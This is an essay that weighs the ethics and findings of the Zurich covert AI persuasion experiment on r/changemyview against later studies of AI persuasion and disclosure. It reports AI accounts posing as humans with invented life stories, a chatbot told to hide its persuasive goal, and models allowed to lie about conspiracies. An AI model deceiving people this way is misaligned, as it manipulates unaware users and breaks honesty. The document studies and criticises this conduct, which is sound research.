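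People can consent to a study without being told everything about it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, all participants gave informed consent without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against participants' views over eight weeks, whenever the topic came up naturally. Both studies appeared in 2026, too late for the Zurich team to copy, but the principle was already familiar. Trott gives the example of a Turing test, whose participants know they are in an experiment but not whether they are talking to a computer. The moderators also pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview discussions.

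These designs can show whether AI is more persuasive than people, but not how unsuspecting members of a live forum behave. Hurst's requirement that no alternative exist may well be met for that narrower question. Whether the experiment was justified then depends on how well it answered that question.

Dominique Sprumont, who heads the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that the project's scientific quality was "more than dubious" and that "Bad science is bad ethics." Scientific quality bears directly on consent. Angeliki Kerasidou, an Oxford bioethicist, told Ho that high social value can justify deception. A study has that value only if it can produce a reliable answer, and this one's comparison with human commenters was too weak for that. The researchers had chosen that design, and they had a good opportunity to reconsider it when the committee asked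 for a better justification.

Trott also asks why anyone should assume that the researchers' own use of persuasive AI was harmless if they believe the technology is dangerous. The comparison goes a little too far, because much of the danger comes from scale and from the aims of whoever runs the accounts. But he is right that the researchers had the burden of proof. They asserted that the topic was important and the harm small, but never published a careful weighing of the two.

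The debriefing was only partly adequate. The researchers had planned to disclose the experiment and did approach the moderators. The moderators told members a month later, nearly half a year after some original posters had become part of the experiment. The published version of the researchers' notice to the moderators includes no way for original posters to withdraw their data. Ending all use of the dataset eventually had the same effect as withdrawal, but only after the public outcry.

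### Permission from the forum

The researchers' case is weakest on Hurst's last condition. Even if telling OPs would have spoiled the results, the researchers could have told the handful of moderators about the accounts while keeping everyone else unaware. The obstacle was that the moderators would probably have refused, which is a poor reason for not asking. The moderators were not hostile to research in general. One told Retraction Watch that they were "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers", especially those who approach them beforehand, but would not accept the active manipulation of members.

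Hurst compares the moderators to a school administration, whose permission researchers need before they enter the building. The administration's approval doesn't replace individual consent, but it gives people who know the place a chance to spot problems. Hurst doesn't claim that volunteer moderators are entitled to consent for almost four million people, but CMV's moderators could have told the team at once how members would feel about an AI posing as a rape survivor. Sprumont, too, considers deliberately breaking a community's rules more serious than deception alone, because members base their trust on those rules.

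Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, claimed that the experiment had damaged the forum itself. She asked whether CMV could still serve its purpose if members could no longer trust that they were talking to people. The worry is plausible, but the experiment's effect would be difficult to separate from that of AI-generated text in general. Some of the lost trust was also misplaced, since the experiment's 13 accounts had gone undetected. MacGregor himself thought the researchers were well-meaning and right about the challenge AI poses, and hoped the episode would draw attention to how few civil, human spaces remain online.

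Other researchers criticized the experiment and feared for their own work. Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities at Georgia Tech for more than two decades, called it the worst violation of internet-research ethics she had ever seen, "no contest". Several scholars compared it unfavorably with Facebook's 2012 emotional contagion study, which altered users' news feeds for a week to see whether their own posts became more or less positive. Fiesler told The Atlantic that the Reddit case "felt a lot more personal". Facebook had rearranged posts by users' real friends, while the Zurich team had invented people talk to its subjects.

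In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research says the experiment wronged the groups that the AI impersonated, as well as the original posters, the forum and other scientists. It warns that companies use ethics scandals as an excuse to restrict public-interest research while they continue to experiment on their own users. The Coalition therefore wants review boards and journals to be more vigilant, and laws that make companies disclose their experiments on the public. It thinks many more unethical AI experiments are probably under way in industry, but gives no evidence for this.

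### Whether to publish

The university and the moderators disagreed about whether the results should be published. The university argued that suppressing them would be disproportionate, because the experiment was over and the public would lose useful knowledge. The moderators answered that publication would "dramatically encourage further intrusion by researchers". Scientists run studies largely in order to publish them, so withholding publication is a penalty they will notice. It was also one of the few penalties available, because the ethics committee could not block studies and had responded to this one with a warning.

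The deterrence argument is fairly persuasive, but the way the withdrawal happened served the public badly. By then the draft was circulating and its main claim had spread worldwide, and the public lost the chance to check it. A full paper would have had to fill the gaps in the abstract, and reviewers could have demanded further analyses. The Atlantic called it "its own sort of shame" that probably nobody would ever fully assess the finding.

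Even without publishing, the researchers could have preserved the evidence by giving independent analysts the delta counts by condition, including those for deleted posts, but not the OPs' profiles or any text that identified them. That would have kept most of the penalty of not publishing and let someone correct the headline figure. Although the moderators would at least have been asked, they might reasonably have refused this as well, because it would still have used people's data without their permission.

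## How the experiment compares with other evidence on AI persuasion

A covert experiment on a live forum can show how people respond to AI when they are defending their own opinions and believe everyone in the discussion is human, which surveys rarely do. Other researchers have since studied several questions about AI persuasion separately, such as how AI compares with expert persuaders and how people react when they learn what a chatbot is trying to do.

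### OpenAI's test on r/changemyview posts

OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on posts from CMV without posting on the forum. It described the test in the system card for o3-mini, a safety report released with the model in January 2025, midway through the Zurich experiment (OpenAI, 2025). The company collected existing CMV posts and persuasive human replies, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. Across 3,000 evaluations, a randomly chosen reply from GPT-4o, o1 or o3-mini outscored a randomly chosen human reply roughly 80% to 90% of the time.

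OpenAI puts this at the 80th to 90th percentile and says that clearly superhuman performance would be well above the 95th. Zurich's Generic condition, which used GPT-4o among other models, reached the 98th percentile of CMV users. That doesn't mean it met OpenAI's threshold, because OpenAI compared individual replies, while the Zurich researchers compared a condition's average success rate with those of individual people. OpenAI's human replies were also selected for persuasiveness, so they were harder to beat than Zurich's baseline, which included every root-level comment.

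OpenAI's test can't show whether any original poster would have changed their mind. Its sample post argues that guests should take off their shoes by default. An evaluator who doesn't hold that opinion can recognize a good reply to it, but has no view to change. A delta is a crude measure, but it comes from the person whose view was challenged.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and people much more fairly in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. They ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

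| Human persuaders | Shift over control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them were then coached by practicing against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place, but they still lost.

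By these figures, AI moved people about 2.7 times as far as random laypeople did, and 1.6 times as far as the debaters. Zurich's larger ratio of "three to six times" isn't comparable, because a delta is a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the effect of comments on readers follows a bell curve, and readers give a delta once the effect passes some threshold. If human comments pass it 2.7% of the time, shifting the whole curve by only 0.42 standard deviations raises the rate to 6.6%. That is 2.4 times as many deltas, the ratio Zurich would have if none of the discarded posts had earned a delta.

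Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's lead to the amount of information it supplied. The AI wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to +1.6). The limit also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

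This explanation only partly applies to CMV. Speed matters much less there, because a commenter can spend half an hour on a reply and include as many facts as a model would. But most people won't put that much work into a reply to a stranger, while a model can write one for every post. AI's advantage over the average commenter is therefore easy to believe, but the laboratory result gives less reason to expect such a large advantage over the forum's most dedicated debaters.

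The format also put the Zurich accounts at a disadvantage, since they hardly ever replied a second time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also led by Hackenburg, found that a conversation was more persuasive than a single message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The figures still imply a shift of about 7 points from a single message, so one-off comments can persuade.

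In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised 21.3 pence more per person than the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised 6.6 pence more. The donation result matters because giving away money costs people something, whereas they might report a new opinion to please a researcher or give a delta to be polite.

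The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. An OP's change of mind could fade in the same way.

### Whether the null result on personalization is unusual

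In the Zurich experiment, the Personalization condition had no detectable advantage over Generic. This fits the 2025 study. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports that the study found tailoring answers to people's attitudes and demographics "did not do very much", while packing them with facts helped.

Hackenburg and colleagues' later experiments suggest a reason. They tested whether AI's lead over humans varied with 14 characteristics of the person being persuaded, including demographic and political ones. After correction for multiple tests, only the person's initial attitude to the issue and how much they knew about it made a significant difference. An OP's post reveals a good deal about both, and the Generic models also received the post. This evidence is indirect, since a trait could be useful for tailoring a message even if it doesn't affect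 AI's lead over humans.

So the null result isn't surprising, but the Zurich experiment was too small to add much evidence for it. These studies also don't test the kind of personalization that people may have most reason to fear, in which a model draws on months of private conversations with someone.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Another study that hid its persuasion produced a very different result. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three arms in a preregistered field experiment:

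- **Stealth:** a custom-built chatbot argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, over eight weeks.
- **Unmodified:** an ordinary chatbot with no instructions to persuade.
- **Overt:** the ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation that openly tried to persuade the participant.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one overt conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The gap is too large for sampling error to explain. If the arms were of equal size, even a rough 95% interval that ignores participants' earlier attitudes would cap the stealth effect at about 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the overt effect.

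This does not necessarily refute the Zurich results, because the two covert experiments concealed different things. Participants in Kalla's stealth arm knew they were using a chatbot but didn't know it had an agenda. CMV's original posters (OPs) knew that every direct reply was supposed to challenge them, but didn't know that some came from an AI. In that respect, the Zurich comments resemble Kalla's overt conversation more than the stealth arm. An OP has written out a position, asked for objections and promised to answer them, unlike someone who asks a chatbot for help with a recipe. A chatbot that must wait for its topic to come up may get few chances to argue, and it can't argue too hard without revealing its agenda.

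The studies also measured different outcomes. Kalla measured attitudes to an economic policy, on which many people have firm political loyalties. A delta can mark a small concession on any topic, political or not, and OPs are supposed to post only if they are willing to reconsider. Frequent deltas on CMV and almost no attitude change in Kalla's stealth arm could therefore easily both be accurate findings.

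Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Simon similarly calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that it is difficult to get someone's attention, and harder still to shift a view they already hold. The same objection applies to the Zurich experiment, even though it took place outside a laboratory, because CMV, unlike most of the internet, supplies an attentive audience that has volunteered to be challenged. The deltas are therefore poor evidence of what the same accounts would achieve under a news article or in a family group chat.

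Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world. The Zurich accounts are a modest counterexample, since they earned 137 deltas from people who did not know they were in a study. They also show why a lack of visible cases is weak evidence. CMV's members learned about the accounts because the researchers told them, and someone running a political campaign would have no reason to do so. Still, if AI were shifting opinion on a large scale, some of the effect should appear in polls or election results even if the accounts stayed hidden.

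### Whether disclosure would have ruined the experiment

The Zurich researchers argued that they could not tell anyone about the AI without spoiling the study. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested how disclosure affects persuasion. In July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. They took the issues from the 2025 study, along with its most effective persuasion prompt, which told the chatbot to argue with facts and evidence and to hide its goal. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the notice on the survey page differed.

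Participants who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label moved 13.1 points. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its purpose, and moved only 6.3 points. They also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

This finding gives the Zurich researchers some support. People respond differently when they know the purpose of a conversation, so a study that tells them the purpose doesn't measure how they respond when they are unaware of it. But half the effect remained even after an unusually blunt warning, and researchers can still compare different kinds of argument if they give every group the same warning.

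The warning also disclosed an intent to persuade, which CMV's OPs already knew commenters had. The Zurich accounts concealed that an AI was writing and that the people it described did not exist. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment provides little evidence about the effect of revealing a hidden AI, because 98% to 99% of participants in every group realized they were talking to one, with or without the label. They say it doesn't settle whether labels are useful in feeds, where people may not know who or what wrote a post.

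*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies that come closer to that question. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner introduced as either a person or an AI. A language model wrote all the replies. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. If this held on CMV, an honest label might even have made the AI's arguments more persuasive. But it may well not hold there, since some OPs care more about their posts than most people care about exercise times, and members who value a human forum might refuse to engage with a labeled account.

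A label would also have made the invented identities impossible, since an account can't admit to being an AI and claim to have survived abuse. Tomaino's comparison varied only whether people believed their partner was human, so it can't show how much a false life story adds. It may add less than one would expect, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and the first group combines several techniques, so a supposed survivor's testimony could still be powerful on some topics.

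A warning had a smaller estimated effect in *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations in which an AI argued against conspiracy beliefs. Among participants told that the AI would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points. This was about 1.8 points less than without the warning, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95% interval includes a reduction in the effect of up to about 6 points, so a halving like the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found remains possible. The results may also differ because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the order to conceal the goal, which sounds far more sinister than a plain statement that the AI will try to persuade.

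### What the other designs have replaced

| Study | Setting | What people knew | Outcome | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | Public forum | Nothing about the AI or the experiment | Deltas | All root-level comments, and individual users |
| OpenAI | Offline ratings of replies to old CMV posts | OPs took no part | Evaluators' grades | Persuasive CMV replies |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Online text conversations | Consented, but not told whether their partner was an AI | Attitudes and donations | Laypeople, debaters and canvassers |
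| Kalla | Private chatbot over eight weeks | Stealth arm did not know the chatbot's aim | Political attitudes | None |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Short chatbot conversation | Nearly all knew it was an AI, and one group also knew its purpose | Political attitudes | None |

The Zurich experiment is now largely redundant as evidence that AI can out-persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to human or AI partners, recruited much stronger human persuaders and measured how far opinions moved, all with informed consent. Kalla has also shown that researchers can study hidden persuasion over weeks without experimenting on a public forum.

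Researchers can study lies this way as well. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models that were allowed to lie argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could raise belief in the theories as well as lower it. Telling them to use only accurate information made their arguments for conspiracies far less effective, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. A similar design could compare models free to invent a biography with models forbidden to, which the Zurich experiment did not do.

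None of these studies shows how members of a real community respond when an AI pretends to be one of them. The Zurich experiment is the only one in the table that put people in that situation. A study on a forum whose members had agreed in advance to take part knowing that some accounts might be AI could come close, although they would read more suspiciously than CMV's members did.
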